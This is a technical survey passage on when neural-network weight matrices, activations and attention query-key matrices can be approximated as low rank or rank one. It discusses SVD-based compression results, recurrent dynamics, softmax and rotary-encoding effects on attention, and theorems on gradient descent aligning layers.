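Several compression papers report that activations have a stronger low-rank structure than weights. *Lillama* (2024) credits this finding to Chen and colleagues (2021), who developed DRONE, and to Yu and Wu (2023), and reports the same for the transformer layers it examined. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes Yu and Wu's result the same way. The paper on Bayesian optimisation also found high-rank weights and low-rank features in current language models.

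The second-moment matrix of a layer's outputs is WCWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix and C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. It can be close to low rank because C is, even if W has a flat spectrum. The low rank is then a property of W on those inputs, so anyone who finds it has learned about the data as well as the weights.

The rank of the activations depends on the kind of data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that inputs with low-rank embeddings produce attention matrices that a low-rank matrix can approximate well, whereas the high-rank embeddings of text and images produce attention matrices that cannot be compressed. It also finds that nonlinear functions, normalisation and the addition of each layer's output gradually raise the rank of the representation, so SVD often approximates early layers better than late ones. Compressing Chronos, a forecasting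 model, cut its inference time by 65.4% and its memory use by 81.4% with no loss of accuracy. The result for text is compatible with the reports that language models' activations have lower rank than their weights, since those reports do not compare text with time series. However, activations can have lower rank than the weights and still be far from rank one.

### What weighting gained in practice

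The gains over plain truncation are large. Wang and colleagues removed 20%, 40% and 60% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model that always assigns equal probability to N tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of N. The original model had a perplexity of 5.68.

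| Method | Weighting before the SVD | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | None | 20,061 | 52,489 | 105,474 |
| FWSVD | Effect on the loss, per input coordinate | 1,727 | 18,156 | 32,194 |
| ASVD | Average size, per input coordinate | 11.14 | 1,407 | 57,057 |
| SVD-LLM (weighting only) | Full second-moment matrix | 7.94 | 13.73 | 66.62 |

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 20,061 is not much better than random guessing. But the weight matrices in these models are still far from rank one. Storing one component of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, so removing 20% of the parameters leaves 1,638 components, and removing 60% leaves 819. Even with 819 components chosen to suit the data, the perplexity is more than ten times the original. The table is good evidence that truncation should take the inputs into account, but it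 provides no evidence that one component would be enough.

Plain truncation did less harm in larger models. After it removed 20% of the parameters, perplexity was 946 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion one and 11.27 for the 65-billion one. With SVD-LLM, the perplexities for the same models were 6.61, 5.63 and 6.58. Larger matrices may contain more redundant components, or their inputs may be spread more evenly, but perplexity alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

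The advantage of the full second-moment matrix over coordinate-wise scaling also depends on the test data. Wang and colleagues estimated the matrix from 256 samples of WikiText-2, which they also used for testing. On C4, a collection of web pages, SVD-LLM and ASVD had similar perplexities at 20% compression (15.84 and 15.93). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because ASVD also searches for a suitable rank for each matrix, while SVD-LLM removes the same share from every matrix. Estimating the matrix from C4 instead lowered SVD-LLM's perplexity on C4 from 15.84 to 13.77 and raised it on WikiText-2 from 7.94 to 8.62.

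Computing the optimum accurately also matters. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) found that the Cholesky factorisation failed outright on one matrix from LLaMA-3 8B. On another, with 60% removed, it gave an output error of 5.98, where the theoretical minimum was 3.52. Replacing the factorisation with a second SVD reached the minimum in both cases. On LLaMA-7B with 20% removed, this change alone lowered the perplexity from 7.94 to 7.43, and choosing a separate rank for each matrix lowered it further to 7.12. On LLaMA-3 8B, the perplexity was 6.14 before compression, 11.82 with the first SVD-LLM and 8.01 with the new version.

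### From the layer's output to the network's

FWSVD uses the loss, rather than the inputs, to judge which weights matter most. In *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) estimated each weight's importance by its average squared gradient, which approximates its Fisher information. Weighting each entry separately generally leaves the problem without a closed-form solution, so they summed the scores for each input coordinate and multiplied the corresponding weights by the square root of the sum.

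FWSVD's weighting resembles data weighting. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the input coordinate times the gradient at the output, so for a single token, the summed score is the squared input coordinate times the squared length of the output gradient. FWSVD therefore gives more weight to large input coordinates, especially on tokens where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output.

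Hsu and colleagues tested FWSVD on BERT, a language model, by truncating its twelve layers to 33% of their components. Averaged over the tasks of the GLUE language benchmark, the original model scored 84.1, plain truncation 42.9 and FWSVD 59.4. FWSVD did better even though its reconstruction error in the weights was no smaller. Further training raised the scores to 80.1 for plain truncation and 82.2 for FWSVD. But such training can also make the remaining components do the task in a new way, so the scores before it are the relevant ones for judging faithfulness to the original network.

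Two approximations with equal error at one layer's output can affect the loss very differently, depending on the direction of the error (*IO-SVD*, 2026). Later layers amplify errors in some directions and damp them in others. In a language model, attention also carries errors to all later positions in the text (*Complete-SVD*, 2026).

The data-weighted SVD can take this into account. To first order, an output error e changes the loss by the dot product of e with the loss gradient at that layer's output. Let G be the second-moment matrix of these gradients. If the gradients are independent of the inputs, the expected squared change in the loss is

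‖G^½ (W − B) C^½‖²

and truncating G^½WC^½ minimises it. Complete-SVD uses an input matrix and a gradient matrix in this way. In the earlier example, suppose the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the first output as to the second, so that G^½ = diag(100, 1). Then G^½WC^½ = diag(10, 1), and the first component leads again. Plain truncation of diag(10, 1) keeps the first component, weighting by the inputs keeps the second, and weighting by both returns to the first. All three are optimal, each for a different error.

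The formula holds only for small errors, and gradients are rarely independent of inputs. A softmax after the matrix can magnify or cancel errors in ways that a local gradient does not capture. Truncating one layer also changes the inputs of the next. *AA-SVD* (2026) and *SAES-SVD* (2026) criticise methods that ignore this shift by relying on the original inputs, and *LACE-SVD* (2026) concludes that minimising each layer's error separately does not preserve the output of the whole model.

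SVD-LLM includes a correction for shifted inputs, which refits part of each truncated matrix to the outputs of the already compressed layers below it. The correction lowered perplexity from 66.62 to 42.30 with 60% of the parameters removed, but raised it slightly, from 7.94 to 8.25, with 20% removed. Interpretability researchers avoid the problem of shifted inputs when they replace only one matrix, but not when they replace several at once.

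### Applying the same matrix repeatedly

A recurrent network feeds its own state back through the same weight matrix at every step. An approximation that is accurate for one step can then fail completely after two. Consider

```
J = [ 0    10 ]
    [ 0.1   0 ]
```

The matrix J = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]] has singular values 10 and 0.1, so its gap ratio is 100 and its energy share is 99.99%. Starting from (1, 1), one step gives (10, 0.1) and the next returns to (1, 1). J squared is the identity matrix, so the activity repeats every two steps. The rank-one approximation keeps the 10 and replaces the 0.1 with zero. Its first step gives (10, 0), an error of 1%, but its second gives (0, 0), and the activity stays at zero from then on.

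The reason is visible in the powers of a rank-one matrix. Applying σuvᵀ t times gives

(σuvᵀ)^t = σ^t (v·u)^(t−1) uvᵀ

Each additional step multiplies the result by σ(v·u), the only eigenvalue of the rank-one matrix that can differ from zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it does not turn, and the size of the largest one determines whether repeated application makes activity grow or fade. For a rank-one matrix, it depends on both the strength σ and the overlap v·u between the read and write directions. J's leading component writes to the first coordinate and reads the second, so its two directions are perpendicular and it never reads its own output. The weak component carries that output back to the second coordinate, and together the two components give J the eigenvalues 1 and −1.

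The worst-case bound does not rule this out. Over two steps, it allows an error of up to 2σ1σ2 times the length of the input, because a strong component can amplify a small error from the previous step. For J, the bound is twice the input's length, even though σ2 is only 0.1. The actual error is as long as the input, because two steps of J return the input unchanged while the approximation gives zero.

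Weighting by the data does not help here either. On the two states that the cycle visits, the data-weighted rank-one approximation of J has an eigenvalue of about 0.2, so activity shrinks to about a fifth at each step. The weighting minimises the error in the next state, but the component of J that sustains the cycle contributes almost nothing to that state.

J's gap ratio also depends on the units in which one measures its two coordinates. If the second coordinate is measured in units a tenth as large, J becomes the matrix that simply swaps the two coordinates, with both singular values equal to 1. The eigenvalues stay the same. (The change of units leaves the dynamics of a linear network intact, but a nonlinear function applied to each neuron can break the equivalence.)

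Rank-one truncation is much safer for symmetric matrices. Their read and write directions are the same up to sign, so their eigenvalues have the same sizes as their singular values, and truncation keeps the dominant eigenvalue. Applying the matrix repeatedly improves the approximation, provided that the starting state has some component along v1. With a gap ratio of 10, the dropped part of the activity shrinks at least tenfold relative to the kept part at every step.

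### A rank-one component in a random recurrent network

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied how this overlap affects networks with a nonlinear response. Their weight matrix is the sum of a random matrix of strength g and a rank-one matrix mnᵀ/N, where N is the number of neurons. The rank-one part projects activity onto n and produces output along m. Its singular value depends on the lengths of the two vectors, while its eigenvalue is their overlap mᵀn/N.

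Without the rank-one part, activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. A weak overlap adds no lasting structure. If the overlap is strong enough (above 1 when the random part is negligible), the network can sustain activity along m without input, in either of two opposite states. Strengthening the random part weakens this structure and eventually makes the activity chaotic, though some structure can survive.

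If m and n are perpendicular, the rank-one part has no effect on the network's spontaneous activity, however large its singular value. It adds activity along m when the network receives an input along n, but not when the input is perpendicular to n. In simulations with 3,500 neurons, the response to an input lay mostly in the plane spanned by m and the input vector, as the theory predicts. One can therefore understand such a network from a few vectors, but the singular value alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

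Here the random and structured parts are unrelated by design, but training can relate them. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 neurons on three tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels. They subtracted the initial weights W0 from the final ones and truncated only the difference. For networks that started from zero weights, the loss fell to zero when they kept two, four and six components of the difference in the three tasks, respectively. For networks that started from random weights, they needed between two and ten components on average to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value.

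The effect of these few components also depends on the initial weights, W0. Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W0, which preserved its statistics but destroyed its relation to the learned change. Performance dropped sharply unless the initial weights were very weak.

Suppose a linear network with one input vector m and one output vector w is trained to turn a constant input into a target output. If the initial weights are zero, the first change from training is proportional to wmᵀ, which maps activity along m to activity along w. These vectors are nearly perpendicular in a large random network, so all the eigenvalues of this rank-one change are close to zero. The change can still produce the output because the signal needs to pass through it only once. Larger eigenvalues appear only as training continues.

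With random initial weights, the first change is proportional to (Bᵀw)(Bm)ᵀ, where B is the inverse of I − W0. Bm is the activity that the input produces after circulating through W0, and Bᵀw is the direction in which activity most affects the output after circulating through W0. The change is still rank one, but both vectors depend on W0, so someone who compares them only with m and w may not recognise either.

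To first order, this match amplifies the effect of the change by 1/(1 − g²)², which is 2.4 for g = 0.6. Shuffling W0 removes the amplification, so the output reaches only 41% of its target. Simulations also showed a loss after shuffling, but its size did not closely match the prediction, especially for the larger of two targets.

Schuessler and colleagues found the same pattern in a more practical model, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Training changed the weights by a nearly low-rank matrix, although the final weight matrix was not close to low rank. Keeping the initial weights and ten components of the change preserved the final accuracy, whereas truncating the whole matrices required more than half of the 256 components to get close to it.

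### Low-rank networks beyond machine learning

Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, asked how often researchers can replace a large network of interactions with a few equations. They computed the singular values of 679 real networks, including brains, ecosystems and social networks, and found that the values usually fell quickly. The stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of vertices, but 10% is still more than 2,000 for the fruit fly's brain, which has 21,733 vertices in their data.

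They also bounded the error of a reduced model that tracks only the network's state along the n leading input directions. For a linear system in continuous time, whose state x changes at rate Wx, the error in the reduced rate of change is at most σₙ₊₁/√n times the length of x. Nonlinear systems have a similar bound with an extra term that depends on how each element responds to its own state. In their model of gut microbes, the singular values fell faster than the error did.

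The bound limits the error in the rate of change at one moment, so it does not guarantee an accurate trajectory. For example, if the state x changes at the rate Jx and starts at (0, 1), the reduced model with one variable predicts that the second coordinate stays at 1. The model's rate of change is exactly right at the start, and the error in that rate is never more than 0.1 times the length of the state. But the true second coordinate grows exponentially and reaches about 74 after five units of time.

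Thibeault and colleagues proved that r variables can exactly reproduce a system's dynamics along the r input directions of W if W has rank r and each element's rate of change is a constant multiple of its own state plus a function of its entry in Wx. Many recurrent neural networks have this form, but the guarantee requires every singular value after the r-th to be exactly zero. To demonstrate the reduction on a trained network of 669 neurons, they first shrank its singular values with a denoising procedure. As they added variables up to the rank of the denoised matrix, the reduced model came to reproduce the network's repeating cycle of activity.

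For other dimensions, they compared the behaviour of the full and reduced models directly, checking, for instance, whether an epidemic breaks out at the same infection rate in both. They recommend choosing the number of variables according to the errors one can tolerate, and they warn that assuming low rank without checking can oversimplify a system. The reduced variables are also harder to interpret. Each one generally mixes almost all the original elements, and in the epidemic model, the equations for the reduced variables contain interactions among three of them, even though people infect each other only in pairs.

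## When can an attention head's query-key matrix be read as rank one?

An attention head applies a softmax to its scores, so an error in the scores matters only if it changes the attention weights. Some large errors don't change the weights at all, and a small error can be enough to change which token gets most of the attention.

Suppose a head's query-key matrix is diag(10, 1), the earlier example with a gap ratio of 10. If the current token is at (1, 1), a token at (1, 1) scores 10 + 1 = 11 and a token at (1, −1) scores 10 − 1 = 9. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Under the rank-one approximation, both tokens score 10, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Removing the leading component instead leaves scores of 1 and −1, which give the original weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

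### What the softmax cancels

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that two lists of scores produce the same attention weights exactly when one list is the other with a constant added to every score. Adding c to every score multiplies every exponential by e^c, and dividing by their sum removes that factor. Conversely, the ratio of two attention weights is e raised to the difference between their scores, so lists that produce the same weights must have the same differences between scores.

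The leading component contributes σ1(u1·x)(v1·y) to a score. If the key side, v1·y, is the same for every token in the text, this term adds the same amount to each of the current token's scores, so the softmax cancels it, however large σ1 is. If instead the query side, u1·x, is the same for every current token but v1·y varies, the term favors the same tokens whichever token is current, and that may be the head's whole function.

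The absolute size of the error matters too. If an approximation changes no score difference by more than δ, the ratio of any two attention weights changes by a factor of at most e^δ. The share of attention that moves between tokens is therefore at most tanh(δ/4), which is 2.5% for δ = 0.1, 24% for δ = 1 and 46% for δ = 2. In the example, δ is 2 and the share that moves is 38%.

The gap ratio gives no information about δ. Dividing the example matrix by 10 leaves the ratio at 10 but changes the scores to 1.1 and 0.9. The true weights are then 0.55 and 0.45, so the rank-one approximation, which splits attention evenly, is nearly right. Multiplying the matrix by 10 also leaves the ratio at 10, but the scores become 110 and 90. The first token then gets practically all the attention, while the approximation still splits it evenly.

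Larger scores also allow more complicated attention weights. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) shows that even after removing what the softmax cancels, the rank of the scores and the size of the residual don't determine how well a low-rank matrix can reproduce the head's output. In one family of examples with rank-one scores, the rank required for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the scores' size. A rank-one query-key matrix therefore doesn't imply a rank-one matrix of attention weights.

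### Measuring only what affects attention

One can remove the irrelevant constants before computing any spectrum. *WildCat* (2026), a method for fast approximate attention, subtracts the average key from every key, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) studies the scores for a given text after subtracting each row's average, where a row holds one current token's scores. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) applies an SVD to the same centred scores. Their rank is at most the head dimension, because centring multiplies the score matrix by a projection, which cannot raise its rank. The paper gives a looser bound of the head dimension plus one. The singular vectors of these scores depend on the text, unlike those of the query-key matrix, which are fixed for each head.

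The data-weighted SVD from the previous section can include this centring. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the current tokens' vectors, and let S be the covariance matrix of the vectors they attend to, measured within each text. If the two sets of vectors are independent, replacing M with B causes an expected squared error of

‖C^½ (M − B) S^½‖²

in the centred scores, and truncating C^½MS^½ minimises it. The key side uses the covariance because the softmax cancels whatever the keys have in common. The query side keeps its mean because a preference that all current tokens share still affects attention. In the example, the two keys differ only in their second coordinate, so C^½MS^½ has a single nonzero singular value, and it comes from the component that plain truncation drops.

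This weighting is still approximate, because tokens in the same text are not independent and an error on a token that gets almost no attention usually does little harm. *BELT* (2026), a method for compressing stored keys, therefore weights score errors by the curvature of the softmax. For small errors, the weighted error measures the change in the attention weights.

### A head that finds the largest number

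Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a head whose query-key matrix is very close to rank one. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP layer. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

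Gross and colleagues multiplied the query-key matrix by the embeddings on both sides to get a 64-by-64 table of scores. The rows correspond to the last number in the sequence (the current token), and the columns to the numbers that token can attend to. The table uses the average position vector, so it ignores the order of the numbers. Removing the order-dependent part of the scores changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

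Across the models, σ1 was about 7,800 and σ2 about 13, and the gap ratio was 620 ± 130. The entries of the leading query-side vector were all close to 1/8, as they would be in a constant vector of length one. The entries of the key-side vector rose steadily with the size of the number. After division by √32, the head's usual scaling constant, the score rose by an average of 1.236 from each number to the next. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, whatever the current token is. The value-output matrix then copies the attended numbers to the output, and the model usually predicts the largest.

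Little of σ1 reflects a constant added to every key's score, which the softmax would cancel. If the 64 entries of the key-side vector were evenly spaced and averaged zero, a σ1 of 7,800 would raise the score by about 1.17 per step, close to the measured 1.236. If the key side were mostly constant, the same σ1 would raise the score much less per step.

Even so, a gap ratio of 620 does not guarantee that the rank-one approximation ranks neighbouring numbers correctly. No entry of the dropped part can be larger than σ2, which is 13. After division by √32, this bounds the error in each score at about 2.3, nearly twice the score increase for one step. The bound on the error in the difference between two scores in the same row is √2 times as large, about 3.3. The singular values alone are therefore not enough to rule out misordering numbers up to two apart.

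How much score error the network can tolerate depends on what it copies. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the correct answer typically leads the next-best answer by at least 7 when the head attends only to the maximum. Full attention to a smaller number could typically raise a wrong answer by about 43. A number one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, so it could contribute about 13, more than the margin. A number three below could contribute only about 1. An error of 2.3 in its score would multiply that contribution by 10, which again exceeds the margin, but the same error for a number four below would raise its contribution to only about 3. Score errors therefore matter mostly when the two largest numbers are close together.

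### Proving that the rank-one reading is accurate enough

Gross and colleagues used their interpretation of the model to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. In each proof, they replaced part of the model with a simpler description and assumed the worst case for everything the description left out. An interpretation that misses something important therefore gives a low bound.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs establishes its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Proofs that took only about 2^21 or 2^22 operations guaranteed much lower accuracy. One such proof used the exact table of scores and guaranteed an average accuracy of 70.2%. Replacing the table with a low-rank approximation lowered the guarantee to 67.5% when the approximation's error was bounded carefully, and to 28.4% when it was bounded using only singular values.

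The proof that gives 70.2% uses the exact scores, so the drop from 99.92% comes from shortcuts elsewhere in the proof. The approximation itself accounts for only another 2.7 percentage points. Most of the further drop to 28.4% comes from not knowing the exact error, because the singular-value bound must allow for the worst arrangement of the dropped components.

Models with higher gap ratios also got better guarantees. Among proofs that used the singular-value bound, the gap ratio explained 41% of the variance in the guaranteed share of the true accuracy. On the fitted line, an increase of 100 in the gap ratio corresponds to an increase of two percentage points in that share. But σ1 varied by only about 5% between models and σ2 by about 21%, so differences in the gap ratio mostly reflect differences in the absolute size of σ2. The correlation is therefore consistent with the point that absolute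 errors matter. It also concerns how much accuracy one can prove rather than how well the models work, since nearly all of them get almost every input right.

### Why separate bounds on each factor fail

The table of scores is a product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the key-side embeddings. Approximating each matrix by its strongest component and adding up the errors does not give a useful guarantee.

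One reason is that the strong parts of the other factors multiply a small error in one factor. The largest singular value of a product cannot exceed the product of its factors' largest singular values, so those of the four factors must multiply to at least 7,800. If the dropped part of one factor is 1% as strong as the part that remains, the worst-case bound on the score error is at least 78. Dividing by √32 gives about 14, or 11 steps.

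Gross and colleagues avoided this by computing the mixed terms exactly. They split each embedding factor into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and the query and key weights into one rank-one piece and a remainder each. Multiplying these out gives 36 products. Of these, 35 contain a rank-one piece and are cheap to compute, which leaves only the product of the four remainders. In the model they examined most closely, they bounded the largest difference between two entries in a row of this last product in several ways:

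| Method | Score difference | After division by √32 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and measure | 1.85 | 0.33 |
| Row differences after partial multiplication | 7.94 | 1.4 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 7.6 |
| Row differences, one factor at a time | 97 | 17 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 483 |

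The actual difference is about a quarter of one step, far too small to change the order of two numbers. The Frobenius bound allows a difference of 483, although the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 78. A proof that relies on this bound guarantees nothing, because the bound is compatible with any ranking of the numbers.

The bound from the largest singular values would be exact only if the strongest output direction of each factor matched the strongest input direction of the next. The Frobenius bound is looser because it also counts every weak direction as if it could add to the worst case. For example, the product of four 32-by-32 identity matrices is again the identity, with a Frobenius norm of 5.7, but the product of their four Frobenius norms is 1,024.

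Applying the row-difference method to one factor at a time is not hopeless. Proofs that handled the query-key error this way guaranteed an average accuracy of 31.6%. (The proofs differ in other details, so these percentages do not rank the error bounds by themselves.)

The product of the four remainders differs slightly from what noise would give, although the remainders themselves look like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors were larger for large numbers, perhaps because a large maximum tends to exceed the other numbers by more, so the head can tolerate more noise there.

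For a single head, an interpreter can avoid the problem by decomposing the product directly. This is feasible even with a large vocabulary, because one can compute the SVD from the thin factors without writing out the full table. A softmax or other nonlinear function between layers prevents this shortcut. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors do not accumulate across layers, and they call this a main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

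### Rotary encoding gives every distance its own matrix

The toy models learned a separate vector for each position, so one table of scores could describe the head. Many language models instead use rotary position embedding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a rate that differs between pairs. In a typical head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair turns by about one radian per token, and the slowest takes more than 50,000 tokens to make a full turn.

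When the head takes the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their rotations matters. The query-key matrix for distance D is therefore the transpose of the query weights, times a rotation R_D, times the key weights. The ordinary query-key matrix is the case D = 0.

In a head with only one pair of coordinates, the queries might have a·x in the first coordinate and zero in the second, while the keys have b·y in the first and c·y in the second. At distance zero, the score is (a·x)(b·y). After a quarter turn, it is (a·x)(c·y) up to sign and doesn't depend on b. After a half turn, it is −(a·x)(b·y), so for a given query, the tokens that scored highest at distance zero now score lowest. The matrix has rank one at every distance, but decomposing only the distance-zero matrix doesn't reveal c.

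Sanyal and colleagues point out that the rotation acts inside the head. It therefore cannot make the head depend on an input direction that the query and key weights ignore, and the rank at any distance is at most the head dimension. But the singular values and vectors can change with distance. The distance-zero matrix is thus a reasonable guide to slowly rotating dimension pairs when tokens are close together, but a poor guide to fast-rotating pairs.

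Rotation also changes the spectrum of the keys. Suppose all keys are identical and lie along one direction within a pair. Before rotation, their matrix has rank one. After rotation, keys from many positions spread around a circle, and the leading component has only half the energy. *KV-COBRA* (2026) gives the general explanation that a fixed set of directions must fit an average over all the rotations, which is more even than the original distribution, especially in the fast pairs.

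*SALS* (2025) found that keys in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct consistently need more components to capture 90% of their variance after rotation than before it. In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026), low-rank approximations of equal size had 41% to 64% more error after rotation than before it in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. The rotation depends only on position, so the extra components do not mean that the head responds to more features of the text. Someone interpreting the head should therefore decompose queries and keys before rotation and treat the rotation separately.

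### Heads that attend by distance

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads in which rotation matters more than token content. These heads attend mostly to the token at a fixed distance, such as the one immediately before the current token. This pattern appears as a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights.

Cheng and colleagues searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that gave an average attention weight of at least 0.1 to tokens at some fixed distance between 0 and 4 tokens. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads still gave that distance more than half their usual weight.

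They then stacked each head's queries, before rotation, into a matrix with one row per token, and did the same with the keys. In each model's slash heads, either the queries or the keys had an average energy share above 0.9. Other heads had lower shares and needed many more components to reach 95% of the energy. Yet neither the vectors entering the slash heads nor the query and key weights were close to low rank, so an SVD of the weights alone would not have revealed the pattern.

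In the first layer, Cheng and colleagues traced the near-rank-one matrices to two causes. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings all form a similar angle with a common axis, like lines on the surface of a cone. The embeddings differ in many other directions, but the slash heads' weights pass on the shared axis much more strongly than those differences. Qwen adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys, and these biases are so large that they dominate. (One sentence in the paper says that the biases are the smaller part, which would contradict this explanation and is presumably a slip.)

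In both cases, the leading component is mostly a mean. In a head without rotary encoding, nearly identical keys would add nearly the same amount to every score, and the softmax would cancel it. Rotation prevents this because it turns the same key by a different angle at each position. If every query and every key is the same before rotation, the score for distance D is

A1 cos(θ1D + φ1) + A2 cos(θ2D + φ2) + …

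with one term for each pair of coordinates. The rates θ come from the rotary encoding, and the amplitudes A and phases φ come from the shared query and key. If the phases are such that all the cosines peak at the same distance, the terms add up there and largely cancel elsewhere. The head then attends to that distance, whatever the tokens are.

To test which terms matter, Cheng and colleagues switched off the rotation in six of Qwen's 64 pairs at a time, and did the equivalent in the other models. The slash pattern weakened most when they switched off fast pairs and least when they switched off slow ones. Heads that attend to tokens between 500 and 5,000 positions away gave similar results in Llama and Qwen, with an average energy share above 0.88 for queries or keys. The pattern in these heads is much fainter, with average attention weights of around 0.001 at the preferred distance.

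The distance-only account is strongest for heads whose queries and keys are both nearly constant, but the reported averages show this for only one of the two. If only the keys are constant, a token's content can still affect which distances it attends to, and if only the queries are constant, the content of the other tokens affects their scores. Even at an energy share of 0.9, the remainder is on average about a third as long as the main part, and the softmax can magnify the differences it causes. The fact that the pattern persists on random tokens is therefore better evidence for the account than the energy share alone.

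### Components that the data does not use

Sanyal and colleagues score each singular component of a head's query-key matrix by both its strength and how active it is on data. They run a pretrained model on sample data and measure the variance of the tokens along each component's query and key directions. A component's importance is its singular value times the square root of the product of these two variances. They then keep the most important components until these account for a chosen share of the total.

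The formula should include the key-side variance, because the softmax cancels a component on which all keys agree, but not the query-side variance. Sanyal and colleagues argue that importance should be zero if either variance is zero, but the head that finds the largest number is a counterexample. If its query side were exactly constant, its leading component would get an importance of zero, and the method would discard the component that ranks the numbers. This doesn't happen in the trained models because their query side is only nearly constant. If 1/8 is rounded from an average entry of 0.1243, as Gross and colleagues report, the entries vary by about 11%, which is enough to give the leading component the highest importance because its σ1 is so large. Using the query side's second moment instead of its variance would remove the problem.

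Despite this flaw, the score was more useful than singular values alone. Sanyal and colleagues compared the two rankings in RoBERTa-base, a language model they tested on finding answers in news articles. The original model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 70.81. After they truncated layers 4 to 7, it was 59.77 with the data-aware ranking and 20.73 with the singular-value ranking, even though that ranking kept about ten more components per head. The gain was much smaller in an image classifier, where the data-aware ranking raised accuracy from 76.12% to 76.86% at the same setting.

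Some layers can also be truncated more than others without much loss in performance. On SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering test, RoBERTa-base scored 83.01 before truncation. Keeping 70% of the total importance in layers 8 to 11 lowered the score only to 82.85, but the same rule in layers 4 to 7 lowered it to 52.23, so we cannot tell from importance alone where truncation is safe. In the image classifier, keeping 90% of the importance saved about three times as much computation in the first three layers as in layers 6 to 8, but it also reduced accuracy slightly more.

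With rotary encoding, a component along which all tokens look alike no longer cancels, because it adds an amount to the attention score that depends on the distance between tokens. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge this but say that removing such a component loses at most a positional bias, never information about content. However, positional bias is the main thing a slash head contributes.

Their formula for the truncated weights generally changes the attention scores at every distance except zero, even if all the components are kept. This happens because it expresses queries and keys in coordinates based on the singular vectors, then applies the original rotation to pairs of those coordinates. Projecting the original query and key weights onto the retained singular directions would avoid this by keeping the queries and keys in the coordinates the rotation was defined for. The error would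 then have a bound that does not grow with distance, since rotations preserve length. In Llama-2-7B, keeping 90% of the importance in layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while the same rule in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

None of these heads is close to rank one by this measure. In layers 8 to 11 of RoBERTa-base, which tolerated truncation best, the rule that kept 70% of the importance retained an average of 29 out of 64 components. The model still scored high after truncation, so it can answer these questions without the other 35 components, but this does not show that one component would be enough.

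## When does training produce a nearly rank-one matrix?

The head that finds the largest number has a query-key matrix with a gap ratio of about 620, while the heads of RoBERTa-base are far from rank one. Several theorems give narrow conditions under which gradient descent drives a weight matrix towards rank one. Many of these theorems concern networks with a single output.

### One output and unlimited training

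A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear function between them. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) studied such networks with one output, whose sign assigns the input to one of two classes. They assumed that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, and that the loss keeps falling towards zero as the output grows in the right direction. They also assumed that the network starts with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than it would have if it always output zero.

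Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, every layer's energy share then tends to 1. Each layer's write direction also converges, up to sign, to the next layer's read direction. With the logistic loss and one more assumption about the data, the first layer's read direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved similar results for ordinary gradient descent with suitably small steps.

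Under gradient flow, if W1 and W2 are adjacent layers, W2ᵀW2 and W1W1ᵀ change at the same rate, so their difference stays at its initial value. If that difference is zero, the two layers have the same nonzero singular values, and W1's output directions are W2's input directions. If the difference is zero for every adjacent pair, all layers have the same rank. The network has only one output, so its last layer has one row, and every layer therefore has rank one.

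If the differences do not start at zero, the energy outside each layer's leading component stays below a constant D that depends only on the initial weights. The loss can approach zero only if the outputs grow without limit, which requires each layer's largest singular value, σ1, to grow too. D then becomes negligible next to σ1², even if the smaller components do not shrink.

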